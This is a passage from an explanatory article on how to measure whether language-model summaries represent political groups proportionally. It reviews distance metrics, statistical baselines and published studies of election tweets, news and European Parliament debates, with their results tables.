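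They chose the largest gap because research on algorithmic fairness emphasises limiting the error for the worst-off group, not just the average error. They note that with a fixed, finite number of groups, the choice makes little difference to the theory, because the usual distances are within constant factors of one another. This is no longer true with infinitely many groups, and a sum of gaps can hide a serious disparity for one group.

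The guarantee has a weakness when applied to real parties, because it limits the gap in percentage points rather than relative to each party's share. With a tolerance of 0.05, a party with 4% of the examples could disappear from the output. Peale and colleagues acknowledge that a generator may leave out groups that make up a tiny fraction of the data.

Matching the shares would be trivial if the generator could repeat its examples. The difficulty comes from having to be new, valid and representative at once. The main results say when this is possible:

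- **Finitely many candidate languages and groups.** If the groups don't overlap and cover everything, it is always possible, and a fixed number of distinct examples is enough whichever language is the true one.
- **An infinite list of candidate languages.** With finitely many such groups it is still possible, but the number of examples needed may depend on the true language.
- **Infinitely many groups.** This can be impossible even if there is only one candidate language. If each group is finite, the examples can use up a whole group just as it reaches more than α of everything seen. The generator then owes that group some output but has nothing new to produce from it. It is possible, even with overlapping groups, if only finitely many valid items belong to groups or intersections of groups that can run out in this way.

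Peale and colleagues also show that a fixed number of examples is enough if and only if their "group closure dimension" is finite for every tolerance. This dimension is roughly the largest number of examples after which a generator can still be stuck, because the groups with no new items that are certain to be valid make up too much of what it has seen.

Requiring representative output can make an easy task impossible, even with only two groups. Suppose every candidate language contains zero and all the negative whole numbers, but the languages differ in which positive numbers they contain. A generator that doesn't have to be representative can produce negative numbers indefinitely. If all the examples are positive, a representative generator has to produce positive numbers, and for some sets of languages no fixed number of examples is enough to determine which positive numbers are safe to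 produce.

The last result concerns generators limited to finitely many yes-or-no queries at each step about whether an item belongs to a language or a group. No such generator succeeds for every finite set of languages and groups. An earlier paper had shown that one does exist when the output need not be representative.

Political audits count a handful of groups, so the results for infinitely many groups are not an obstacle. The theory describes what some generator could achieve in principle. It gives no reason to expect an ordinary language model, trained without this condition, to meet it.

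### Rounding in short summaries

Even the best possible summary can have a distance above zero. Three sentences, for example, cannot be split 50/20/30. The closest split is one sentence each, with gaps of −16.7, +13.3 and +3.3 points and a total variation distance of 0.17. The next closest is 2/0/1, at 0.20. Electoral systems have the same limit. In Gallagher's example, parties with 60%, 28% and 12% of the votes compete for five seats, and the Loosemore-Hanby index cannot fall below 8.

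Gallagher shows that the largest-remainder method always produces the allocation with the lowest Loosemore-Hanby index. For the three-sentence summary, the exact entitlements are 1.5 sentences for the left, 0.6 for the centre and 0.9 for the right. Each group first gets the whole-number part of its entitlement, so the left gets one sentence. The remaining two sentences go to the groups with the largest fractions left over, the right (0.9) and the centre (0.6).

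Gallagher's main point is that each method of allocating seats implies its own definition of disproportionality. The d'Hondt method, which many European countries use, minimises the ratio of seat share to vote share for the most over-represented party. In a three-sentence summary, it would give two sentences to the left, none to the centre and one to the right. The left would then get 1.33 times its due share, whereas giving each group one sentence would give the centre 1.67 times its due share. Whether the summary should mention the centre therefore depends on which error the researcher most wants to avoid.

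The simplest correction is to compare a summary with the best split possible at its length. Arredondo, Martínez-Panero and colleagues do something similar for elections in *New indexes for measuring electoral disproportionality* (2020), separating avoidable disproportionality from the part that is inevitable because seats come in whole numbers, so a real election can score zero. By this measure, a three-sentence summary split 2/0/1 has an avoidable distance of only 0.03 in total variation. An audit that skips this step will make models that write short answers look less fair than models that write long ones.

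### Distances that chance alone produces

Chance has a similar effect. Suppose a model picks between two equally deserving parties with equal probability for each mention. Over ten mentions it will often split them 6 to 4 or 7 to 3, and its average total variation distance from equal shares is about 0.12. Over a hundred mentions the average falls to 0.04. The average never reaches zero because a distance can't be negative, so an error towards one party can't cancel an error towards the other. Hung calls this an upward bias and shows that it also affects Wasserstein distance.

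For the two-party model, the bias is about 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of mentions, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1,600 mentions. The bias also grows with the number of groups. A hundred random mentions average a distance of about 0.10 with seven equal parties, compared with 0.04 with two. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance*, study the sum of absolute gaps, which is twice the total variation distance. They prove that, in the worst case, the typical error of the plain estimate is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the number of groups to the sample size. A more elaborate estimator does about as well with n samples as the plain one does with n × ln n, but for a few parties it is easier to collect more answers.

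Estimating Wasserstein distance takes far more data in several dimensions than in one. Hung cites a result that in one dimension the error shrinks at least in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves it. In four dimensions, the corresponding guarantee requires sixteen times the data to halve the error. Researchers who place parties on many issues at once are therefore especially likely to mistake noise for disagreement.

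These effects make raw distances from different samples hard to compare. A model with 30 answers will usually look less proportional than an identical model with 300. A small reference survey has the same effect. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* compares models with groups of survey respondents and warns that a group of 15 people gives a much less stable distribution than a group of 350.

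### Confidence intervals and fair baselines

A good first step is to compute a confidence interval for each group's share. If seven out of ten sentences are about the left, a standard 95% interval for the left's long-run share runs from about 40% to 89%, which includes its reference share of 50%. With 70 out of 100, the interval is 60% to 78%. Both intervals assume that the sentences are independent.

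Many studies use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in a distance. They sample at random from the existing responses, allowing repeats, recompute the distance for each sample and report the range that contains the middle 95% of these distances. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 1,000 resamples of whole responses, which is sensible because sentences in the same response depend on each other.

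Hung warns that such an interval can't show whether the true distance is zero. Suppose the two-party model, which has no preference, happens to split ten mentions 6 to 4. Its measured distance is 0.10, although the true distance is zero. Samples drawn from those ten mentions have an average distance of 0.15, because resampling adds new noise to the old. The interval describes how much the estimate varies, but it is centred on a figure that was already too high.

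A measured distance is better compared with the distance a fair process would produce with the same amount of text. For the twenty posts, the fair process can be the program that picks ten at random. Its average total variation distance from the source is 0.12, and in 29% of runs the distance is at least 0.20, the distance for summary A. A's distance is therefore unremarkable for a single summary, and B's 0.10 is slightly below the program's average.

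The same shares can be strong evidence that the output differs from the reference if they come from more text. Multiplying the Sainte-Laguë index by the number of sentences gives Pearson's chi-squared statistic, a standard test of whether counts fit expected shares. If a hundred independent sentences had A's shares, the statistic would be 16.3, and sampling from the expected shares would produce a value at least that high about three times in 10,000.

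When the reference is itself a sample, such as a survey, Hung recommends a permutation test. The researcher pools the model's answers with the people's, randomly splits them into two sets of the original sizes and recomputes the distance. Repeating this many times shows which distances arise when there is no real difference. *UnpredictaBench* then subtracts the average shuffled distance from the measured one and divides by the standard deviation of the shuffled distances, so a result near zero means the difference is no larger than chance would produce. The same calculation for summary A, with the random program as the baseline, gives 1.2 standard deviations.

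Hong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model since superseded, to answer 498 survey questions that divide Americans, each time as a member of a given demographic group. They then used permutation tests to compare its answers with the real ones. For every group, the two differed significantly on at least 75% of the questions. The researchers prefer such tests to raw distances because deciding which distance counts as "large" is subjective.

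With enough answers, even a gap of half a point becomes statistically significant, although no reader would notice it. An audit should therefore report both the size of the distance and how it compares with the distance expected by chance.

Disagreement between people can also serve as a baseline. Kostikova and colleagues compared the labels that models and people gave to sentences about migrants. The total variation distance between the models' combined labels and the human labels was 0.49. When they split the human labels into two sets, the sets were 0.45 apart on average, while a randomised version of the models' labels was 0.75 from the human labels. Most of the 0.49, which would look very poor without a baseline, was therefore the usual disagreement between people.

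### Averages that hide a tilt

An audit usually covers more than one output, and the way it averages the results can hide the imbalance it is meant to detect. Suppose two models each summarise the twenty posts a hundred times. The first always writes 6/2/2, which is one sentence too many for the left and one too few for the right. The second writes 6/2/2 half the time and 4/2/4 the other half.

Every summary from either model is 0.10 from the source, so both models have an average distance of 0.10. Their average signed gaps differ, however. The first model's is +10 points for the left and −10 for the right, because it tilts the same way every time. The second model's is zero for every group, because its tilts vary and cancel out. *Emulate or Estimate?*, like many papers, averages total variation and Wasserstein distances over survey questions. Such an average measures how far a model typically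 is from the public, but it can't show whether the model leans the same way each time.

Signed averages have the opposite problem. Like pooled shares, they can be perfect even when every summary is one-sided. Researchers can catch both problems by reporting the average distance of the individual summaries together with the distance of the pooled shares. If all summaries have the same length and reference, the pooled distance can never be larger than the average distance. The first model scores 0.10 on both measures, while the second scores 0.10 on the average and zero when pooled because its errors cancel out.

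A similar check is possible for groups on a line. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of how well models imitate people's business decisions, uses Wasserstein distance and also measures how much of the mismatch comes from a shift in the average and how much from a difference in spread. With the left at 0 and the right at 2, the average position of the twenty posts is 0.8. A's average is 0.5, and this shift of 0.3 towards the left accounts for its entire Wasserstein distance. A summary split 6/0/4 also has an average of 0.8, so it has no tilt. Its distance of 0.20 comes entirely from leaving out the centre.

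## Summaries judged by the political balance of their sources

Summaries are the easiest output to check for proportional coverage, because the researcher supplies the material and knows how much of it came from each side. The source reference needs no poll or election result, although whether the sources are a fair standard is a separate question. The researcher can also change the mix of sources and check whether the summary changes with it. A model that gives the left 60% of every summary looks proportional when 60% of the source material is from the left, and only a different mix would reveal that the share is fixed.

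### Summaries that copy whole posts

Extractive summaries are the simplest to measure because each copied post keeps its group label. Dash and colleagues had eight extractive programs each pick 50 tweets from a set of 2,120 about the 2016 US election. The full set was 62% pro-Republican, 31% pro-Democratic and 7% neutral.

Four programs gave pro-Republican tweets more space than their share of the source tweets, and four gave them less. Neutral tweets often got too little space. A proportional summary would have included three or four of them, but SumBasic picked none and two neural programs picked one each.

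Dash and colleagues also applied a looser standard, adapted from a rule that US regulators use to detect discrimination in hiring. A group's selection rate is the fraction of its tweets that enter the summary, and no group's rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's. The program LUHN, for example, picked 2.6% of the pro-Republican tweets and 2.0% of the pro-Democratic ones. The ratio is 0.76, so its summary failed. In total, seven of the eight summaries failed.

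Failing this test is weak evidence of a tilt, because 50 tweets is a small sample. Any summary with two or fewer neutral tweets fails, and about 29% of random draws would have that few. SumBasic's summary was 54% pro-Republican and 46% pro-Democratic, with no neutral tweets. By the chi-squared test, it is the only summary so far from the source that random selection would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

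The ranking of the programs also depends on the reference distribution. One program, LSA, produced a split of 48/40/12, which was the closest to equal shares but the second furthest from the split in the source.

Readers seem to notice large imbalances between parties. *Fairness for Whom?* (Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, 2021) showed six people 50 election tweets, divided almost equally among pro-Republican, pro-Democratic and neutral, and then 15-tweet summaries with various splits. Nobody had told them which side each tweet came from, but most called a summary very fair when the two parties had similar numbers of tweets and very unfair when one party dominated. For tweets about the MeToo movement, their judgements did not follow the balance between male and female writers, probably because the text rarely revealed the writer's sex.

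The source tweets were balanced, so the experiment can't show whether readers prefer equal shares or shares that mirror the source. It does show that ROUGE, a standard quality score based on how many words a summary has in common with human-written ones, can fail to detect political imbalance. A summary with twelve pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones scored about the same as one with six of each.

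### Tracing a model's words back to its sources

*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses three methods to trace a summary written by a language model back to the groups in its source. The first, word matching, credits each word of the summary to every group whose posts contain it. The other two use language models to compare the summary with each group's posts. BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, and BARTScore measures how well the summary follows from the posts.

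Word matching tends to understate imbalance, because words that several groups use count for all of them. In one check, Zhang and colleagues replaced the summaries of tweets about an allergy drug with five tweets written by men. Word matching showed less imbalance than the other methods, since women had used many of the same words. Overlapping vocabulary probably also makes the groups' measured shares more equal, which could make the larger group look under-represented when the source is unbalanced.

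The political results for BERTScore and BARTScore have a different weakness, because they rely on a setting chosen for other material. Both methods produce similarity scores, not shares, so the researchers converted the scores with softmax, a formula that turns any set of numbers into shares adding up to one. An adjustable setting determines how strongly softmax exaggerates differences between the scores. The researchers chose the value at which BARTScore's shares best matched people's labels for summaries of the allergy tweets, with a correlation of about 0.91. People also labelled summaries of restaurant reviews and public debates, but not of election tweets.

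### The two unfairness rates

Zhang and colleagues' Binary Unfair Rate is the percentage of summaries in which at least one group's output share is less than 80% of its source share. In the invented example of twenty posts, summary A (7/1/2) counts as unfair because the centre gets 10% of the text, less than the required 16% (80% of its 20% source share). Summaries B (4/3/3) and C (5/2/3) count as fair.

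Zhang and colleagues' test uses the same 80% threshold as Dash and colleagues' rule, but it is easier to pass because it compares each group with its own source share, not with the group that did best. Summary B gives the left 0.8 times its source share and the centre 1.5 times. B just passes Zhang and colleagues' test but fails Dash and colleagues' rule, because 0.8 is only 53% of 1.5.

The second measure, the Unfair Error Rate, adds up the shortfalls and ignores the surpluses. With p for a group's output share, r for its source share and k for the number of groups:

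Unfair Error Rate = (1/k) × Σ max(0, r − p)

The Unfair Error Rate is the total variation distance divided by the number of groups, because the total shortfall equals the total surplus and is therefore half the sum of the absolute gaps. Summary A's distance of 0.20 gives an Unfair Error Rate of 0.067.

Dividing by the number of groups makes the rate shrink as groups are added. If a fifth of the text would have to move, the rate is 10% with two groups and 2% with ten. This can reverse comparisons between datasets. GPT-4's rate was 9.9% on the allergy tweets, which have two groups, and 5.5% on Amazon reviews, which have five (one for each star rating). Multiplying by the number of groups gives total variation distances of 0.20 for the tweets and 0.27 for the reviews, so the summaries of the reviews were further from their sources, even though their lower rate makes them look fairer.

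### Results for election tweets

For the political test, Zhang and colleagues built 1,350 sets of tweets from Dash and colleagues' election data, varying the proportion of each group. Averaged over the three matching methods, 79.9% of GPT-4's summaries were unfair. The eight models tested on these tweets, all released in 2023 or earlier, produced unfair summaries between 79% and 87% of the time.

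The results varied widely with the matching method. The share of GPT-4's summaries judged unfair was 65.8% with word matching, 78.8% with BERTScore and 95.2% with BARTScore. With BARTScore, the share was between 91% and 97% for every model, so that method barely distinguishes between them. GPT-4's average Unfair Error Rate of 7.0% corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.21, about the same as summary A's, but the distance ranges from 0.13 with word matching to 0.31 with BARTScore.

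An 80% failure rate is also less bad than it sounds, because the program that picks ten of the twenty posts at random favours no group, yet about 64% of its summaries would count as unfair. Only the splits 5/2/3, 4/3/3 and 4/2/4 count as fair. People do no better than models, at least on product reviews, where 95% of human-written summaries were unfair when measured by word matching, compared with 68% of GPT-3.5's.

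Individual summaries often failed to reflect the political balance of their sources, but the results do not show that the models favoured a party, because neither rate records which group was underrepresented.

### Changing the political mix

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, tested whether models consistently favour one side by varying the political mix of the source tweets. They used the same election tweets, excluding the neutral ones, and built 100 sets of twenty for each of three mixes: half left and half right, 75% left, and 75% right. Nine versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, small models that predate today's chatbots, summarised each set. GPT-3.5 then split the summaries into single opinions, and a classifier labelled each opinion left or right. The classifier was 92% accurate on tweets.

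Their score keeps the direction of the error:

score = ½ × [(source left − source right) − (summary left − summary right)]

With only two groups, the right's share is one minus the left's, so the formula reduces to the left's source share minus its output share. This is the left's representation gap with the sign reversed. A score of −0.23 means the left's output share was 23 percentage points higher than its source share. The table converts the scores of the nine models, before any extra training, into output shares.

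| Left's share of the source | Average left share of the summaries | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 51% | 45% to 60% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% to 64% |
| 75% | 72% | 63% to 79% |

When the source was mostly right-wing, every model gave the left far too large a share of the summary. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models lean left. The table also suggests that the summaries changed too little when the balance of the source changed. Doubling the left's share of the source from 25% to 50% raised its share of the summary by only about four percentage points.

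On average, the summaries overrepresented the left by 26 points when it was the minority in the sources and underrepresented it by only 3 points when it was the majority. A model that only pulled lopsided sources towards an even split would make errors of the same size in both directions, so the summaries also tilted left.

Classifier errors explain little of this. If the classifier is 92% accurate on both left-wing and right-wing text, a perfectly proportional summary of the mostly right-wing source would appear to be 29% left instead of 25%. But the classifier was trained on tweets, and nobody knows how it classifies the vague or garbled sentences that weak models produce. Huang and colleagues say that such models need further training to summarise well.

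Fine-tuning often made the imbalance larger. After standard fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, the left's excess on mostly right-wing sources was 25 to 48 points, compared with 20 to 35 before. Adapter tuning, which trains only small added layers, reduced the excess to 11 points for the smaller BART model but increased it for some of the other models. These results show how to detect a political tilt, but they provide little evidence about the politics of current models.

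### FairNews and its five measures

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) introduced FairNews, a dataset of 742 whole news articles about 181 events. Each event has at least one article from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. AllSides, an organisation that assesses media bias, rated the outlets. Thirteen open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarised the articles. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and have 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

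Two of the five measures concern political shares:

- Equal Fairness labels each sentence left, centre or right with a classifier, then subtracts the smallest camp's share from the largest's.
- Ratio Fairness is the Wasserstein distance between the camps' shares of the articles and the classifier's verdict on the whole summary.

The other three measures concern how the summary treats its subjects. Neutralisation is the share of sentences with a neutral tone. Entity Coverage is the share of the people, organisations and places (entities) named in the articles that also appear in the summary. Entity Sentiment Similarity compares the articles' and the summary's tone towards the two most frequently mentioned entities.

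The table shows the mid-sized model the researchers preferred in each family and the largest one tested. Lower values are better for the first two measures and the last.

| Model (parameters in billions) | Equal Fairness | Ratio Fairness | Neutralisation | Entity Coverage | Entity Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12) | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
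| Llama 3 (8) | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 (70) | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The researchers conclude that mid-sized models offer the best balance. The evidence is clearest for Llama, whose mid-sized model did better than the largest on all five measures, though sometimes only slightly. Gemma's did better on four and Qwen's on three. The Llama models come from different releases, so size is not the only difference between them.

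The case for mid-sized models is weaker for political coverage alone. Across three families and two measures of political shares, the preferred mid-sized model had the best score in its family in only two of six cases. The smallest Llama model and the largest Qwen model had the best Equal Fairness scores in their families. The study does show that choosing a larger model does not guarantee more proportional summaries.

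### The missing centre

Thirteen models received equal numbers of articles from the left, centre and right in a test for political tilt. All of them under-represented the centre, which got between 4% and 22% of the output instead of the 33% that proportional coverage would give. The right had the largest share in ten models, and the left had the largest share in the other three, which were among the smaller ones. The 2024 experiment found a leftward tilt, but it used different models, different sources and a different classifier.

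The classifier may have caused part of the centre's shortfall. The source shares came from publishers' ratings, but the summary shares came from the classifier. If it seldom labels anything as centre, the centre's share will appear to shrink even in a perfectly proportional summary. Articles from centrist outlets may also contain few of the partisan cues it looks for. Running the same classifier on the source articles would be a simple check. If it also labelled only about 10% of them as centre, the summaries would not be the cause of the shortfall.

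Many sentences in news reports have no political leaning, but the classifier has to assign each one to a camp. An outlet that repeats what others have reported still adds to its camp's source share, a problem that the Equal Coverage measure addresses.

Chance also inflates the Equal Fairness scores. If each sentence in a twelve-sentence summary had an equal chance of belonging to each camp, the average difference between the largest and smallest camps would be about 0.28. The models' scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.61, so chance probably explains a good part of the difference from zero but not all of it.

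### Confidence is not a share

Ratio Fairness has a more basic flaw. It applies the classifier to the whole summary and treats the classifier's confidence in each label as that camp's share of the content. If the classifier is 80% confident that a text leans right, the text counts as 80% right-wing. But the confidence is an estimate of how likely the text as a whole is to belong to one camp.

A summary that gives equal space to three articles, one from each camp, can still score badly. If it includes a strongly worded right-wing quotation, the classifier might assign 10% to the left, 10% to the centre and 80% to the right. With the camps at 0, 1 and 2, the Wasserstein distance from equal thirds is then 0.70, worse than the average score of any model in the study. A vague summary that the classifier cannot place might get a third for each label and a perfect score of zero, even if it reported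 only one camp's views.

This flaw matters when comparing the two references, because the measures rank the models in roughly opposite orders. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 72B have the two best scores on Equal Fairness and the two worst on Ratio Fairness. Across all thirteen models, the rank correlation is −0.68, where −1 is an exact reversal.

Huang and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between two kinds of fairness. A trade-off would exist if the sources were very unequal, because a summary can't match both the source reference and the equal reference. But every event in FairNews has at least one article from each of the three camps, so the 75 events with exactly three articles have one from each. The two references are identical for those events, so no trade-off is possible. Events with four articles have shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, which are still fairly close to equal.

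The reversal therefore probably comes more from the methods than from the references. One measure counts labelled sentences, while the other uses the classifier's confidence in the whole text. A proper comparison would use the same output shares and the same distance for both references, as is possible with Dash and colleagues' tweets. Until someone recalculates the FairNews results that way, they can't show which models would score better under each reference.

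### Asking for a proportional summary

Dash and colleagues wrote three extractive programs that choose good tweets while giving each group a set share of the summary. The summaries were comparable in quality to those of ordinary programs. A user of a language model can ask for particular shares but can't enforce them.

Zhang and colleagues added the definition of fairness to the prompt. The prompt for the allergy tweets gave the percentages written by men and women, with an instruction to keep the same percentages in the summary, but did not identify which tweets came from which group. For the election tweets, the share of unfair summaries from GPT-3.5 fell from 72.7% to 67.0% as measured by word matching, the only method used for this comparison. The total variation distance fell slightly, from 0.15 to 0.13. With the same kind of prompt, the share of unfair summaries from Llama 2 13B rose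 from 60.1% to 68.4%. Some of its summaries repeated the instructions or included a promise to be fair, which suggests that the model had trouble following the prompt.

Summary length also affected fairness. When GPT-3.5 summarized the allergy tweets, its one-sentence summaries were the least fair and its three-sentence summaries were the fairest. The poor result for one sentence is what one would expect from rounding.

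The FairNews study compared four prompts. The first asked for balanced representation of different perspectives, the second told the model that it was an unbiased assistant, and the third gave detailed guidelines for covering several viewpoints. The fourth listed each article's publisher and political leaning, asked for proportional representation, and explicitly told the model not to equalise the perspectives artificially. The first and fourth prompts set different references, so a summary that follows one could score worse by the other's standard.

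No prompt improved every model on every measure. The detailed guidelines gave the most consistent results. All three families mentioned fewer of the people and organisations in the articles when given such prompts, and the tone towards those they mentioned barely changed. The fourth prompt produced the largest increase in neutral sentences but made the summaries less similar to the articles. For Llama 3 8B, the ROUGE score, which measures word overlap, fell from 0.375 to 0.337. Whether a left, centre or right article came first made no detectable difference to any of the five measures.

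The largest model in each family also compared that family's summaries and chose the fairest. Llama's selections improved Equal Fairness and left the other measures about the same. Gemma's improved Ratio Fairness but did worse on most of the rest, and Qwen's changed little. The instructions to these judges may have contributed to the mixed results. They included both fair coverage of all viewpoints, under the heading of equal representation, and emphasis that matched the sources. These goals conflict whenever the sources are unequal.

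## Measuring how much of each group's material is covered

Share-based tests measure how much of a summary each group gets. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, argue that this is the wrong test because one sentence can represent many people who said the same thing. For example, a single sentence can report that ten people want lower rents.

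In their example, 67% of a set of reviews are positive and mostly repeat two topics, while the other 33% are negative and raise four. A six-sentence summary that matches these shares has four positive sentences and two negative ones. The positive sentences are repetitive because they cover only two topics, and the negative ones leave out half of the complaints. A summary with one sentence per topic avoids both problems, but only a third of it is positive, so a share-based test would rank it far below the repetitive one.

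Li and colleagues add that a language model can write "most" or "a few" to show how many people hold a view. A summary made of copied posts can only show this through repetition.

### Coverage probability

Li and colleagues therefore replace output shares with coverage probability, the chance that a random sentence of the summary reflects a random document from a group. They estimate it in four steps:

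1. GPT-3.5 splits the summary into simple sentences that each state one fact, and a program removes sentences that repeat each other.
2. The program divides each source document into chunks of up to 100 words.
3. An entailment model estimates the probability that each chunk entails each sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the chunk is. "Rents rose by 10%" entails "Rents rose", but not the other way round.
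4. A document's score for a sentence is the highest probability among its chunks. The average of these scores over all the sentences is the document's coverage.

Write c(d) for a document's coverage, c<sub>k</sub> for the average coverage of group k's documents, c̄ for the average over all documents in the set and K for the number of groups. Then:

Equal Coverage = (1/K) × Σ |c<sub>k</sub> − c̄|

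A lower score is better. Equal Coverage agrees with the source reference if no two of the twenty invented posts make the same point, but the two can differ if posts overlap. Without overlap, a random sentence in summary C (5/2/3) has a 5% chance of reflecting a random post from any of the three camps, so the score is zero. In summary A (7/1/2), the chance is 7% for a left-wing post, 2.5% for a centrist one and 3.3% for a right-wing one, and the score is 0.02.

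A useless summary can also get a perfect Equal Coverage score of zero. This happens when no post supports any of its sentences, because every group's coverage is then zero. The score therefore needs to be read alongside the average coverage.

Like other unsigned distances, Equal Coverage can hide a consistent tilt when averaged over many summaries. Coverage Parity therefore averages the signed differences across the whole dataset first:

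Coverage Parity = (1/K) × Σ |average of c(d) − c̄ over all of group k's documents|

The signed averages show which group benefits.

### Results for political tweets and news

Li and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 or earlier, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, on two datasets of texts labelled left, centre or right. In one, the models summarised sets of 20 tweets about topics such as abortion and the energy crisis, using about 50 words. In the other, they summarised sets of four to eight news articles about the same event, using about 100 words. The table compares the models' summaries with sentences extracted at random from the same sources, and with the best and worst extracts that a step-by-step search found.

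| Measure | Political tweets | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Coverage, 13 models | 0.043 to 0.048 | 0.078 to 0.127 |
| Equal Coverage, random sentences | 0.028 | 0.078 |
| Equal Coverage, best and worst extracts | 0.016 and 0.133 | 0.015 and 0.302 |
| Coverage Parity, 13 models | 0.003 to 0.007 | 0.010 to 0.023 |
| Coverage Parity, random sentences | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Every model scored worse than random extraction on the tweets, and only GPT-3.5 matched it on the news. Part of this may be an artefact of the measure. A copied tweet often reflects little except itself, so random extracts have low coverage of every group, and the differences between groups are small. A model's sentences are more general and can each reflect many tweets, which allows larger differences. Comparing the scores with each summary's average coverage would show how much this affects the results.

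Which group the models covered best depended on the material. All 13 models covered left-wing tweets best and centrist tweets worst. On the news articles, ten models covered the right best, three covered the centre best, and all 13 covered the left worst. A similar reversal appeared in two other datasets, where the models favoured supporters of a claim or target in tweets and opponents in news. A fixed political preference in the models does not easily explain this pattern.

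Coverage Parity is also too sensitive to the choice of entailment model to rank the models reliably on the tweets. When Li and colleagues recalculated it with two other entailment models, the new rankings had correlations of −0.13 and 0.01 with the original ranking. On the news articles, the correlations between all three rankings were at least 0.61. Equal Coverage was more consistent, with correlations of at least 0.60 on both datasets.

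The entailment step can also overstate how well long documents are covered, because it uses the highest score among a document's chunks, and a longer document has more chunks that could score highly. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to check how evenly AI search tools draw on the web pages they cite. In a subsample of questions, the coverage of short pages was 15 percentage points below average for GPT-4o mini with web search and 22 points below for Google's AI Overviews. When the researchers averaged the scores over chunks instead, short pages were 2 points above average for GPT-4o mini and 1 point below for AI Overviews. A party that publishes longer documents could therefore look better covered than it is. This should have little effect on Li and colleagues' results, because tweets fit into one chunk and the average lengths of the camps' news articles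 differed by only about 19 words in 436.

### Do people agree with the measure?

Li and colleagues also checked Equal Coverage against human judgement. They took 25 sets of eight Amazon reviews for which Equal Coverage and a share-based measure gave conflicting results for GPT-3.5's summary, and asked three people whether each summary leaned positive, leaned negative or was fair. The judgements were closer to Equal Coverage in 17 cases and to the share-based measure in 8.

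This is weak support because, although the researchers report the difference as statistically significant, coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. They chose product reviews because untrained people find it easier to recognise a positive opinion than a left-wing one, so the test provides no direct evidence about politics.

The instructions also contained a coverage standard. People were to calculate the fraction of each side's unique opinions that the summary mentioned, and call the summary fair if the fractions were about equal. The experiment therefore shows that the software roughly implements this definition of fairness, but not that readers would choose it themselves.

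Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, tried several methods of improving the scores of three small models. Prompting for fairness slightly improved Equal Coverage on political tweets for two of them and worsened it for the third. They also fine-tuned each model to prefer the fairest of several summaries of the same material over the least fair. This improved the scores, lowering them by 6% to 11%, to between 0.037 and 0.042, still above the earlier study's figure for random sentences.

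### Who said what in the European Parliament

Entailment can show that a document supports a sentence, but not that the summary credits the right person. If a summary of a debate attributes the Greens' proposal to the conservatives, the Greens' speech may still support the proposal itself. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, built a measure that accounts for attribution.

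The researchers used 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 members of seven party groups. The debates are old because the researchers needed official translations of the transcripts to study the effect of language, and the Parliament later stopped publishing them. Five models summarised every debate: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). Each model summarised both the English and the multilingual transcript in four ways, which gave 2,000 summaries.

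To score a summary, a separate model, Qwen3, reads only the summary and extracts everything it attributes to a given speaker. BERTScore then compares the extracted text with the original speech. If the summary leaves the speaker out or attributes their position to someone else, the extracted text will be empty or wrong.

An invented debate about spending on doughnuts shows why each speaker should be scored separately. Swapping two speakers' positions lowers the ordinary BERTScore of the whole summary only from 0.79 to 0.72, which is still higher than the 0.62 for an accurate paraphrase. When each speaker is scored separately, the paraphrase scores higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.50 for the swapped version, but the small margin shows that wording still has a large effect on the score.

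The extraction step seems reliable. Three experts checked the extractions for 30 speakers and rated 96% as accurate. Replacing Qwen3 with other models gave similar scores, with correlations of at least 0.74.

BERTScore also has two components, recall and precision, which separate omission from misstatement. Recall measures how much of the speech appears in the reconstruction, so low recall means the summary left things out. Precision measures how much of the reconstruction is supported by the speech, so low precision means the summary attributed things to the speaker that they did not say.

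### Speaking order

A speaker's place in the debate affected their score more than their language did, and most models covered the middle of the debate poorly. The table gives expected scores for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate, calculated from Cunningham and colleagues' regression coefficients. A score of 1 means a perfect match with the speech.

| Model | One step (start/middle/end) | Staged (start/middle/end) |
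|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

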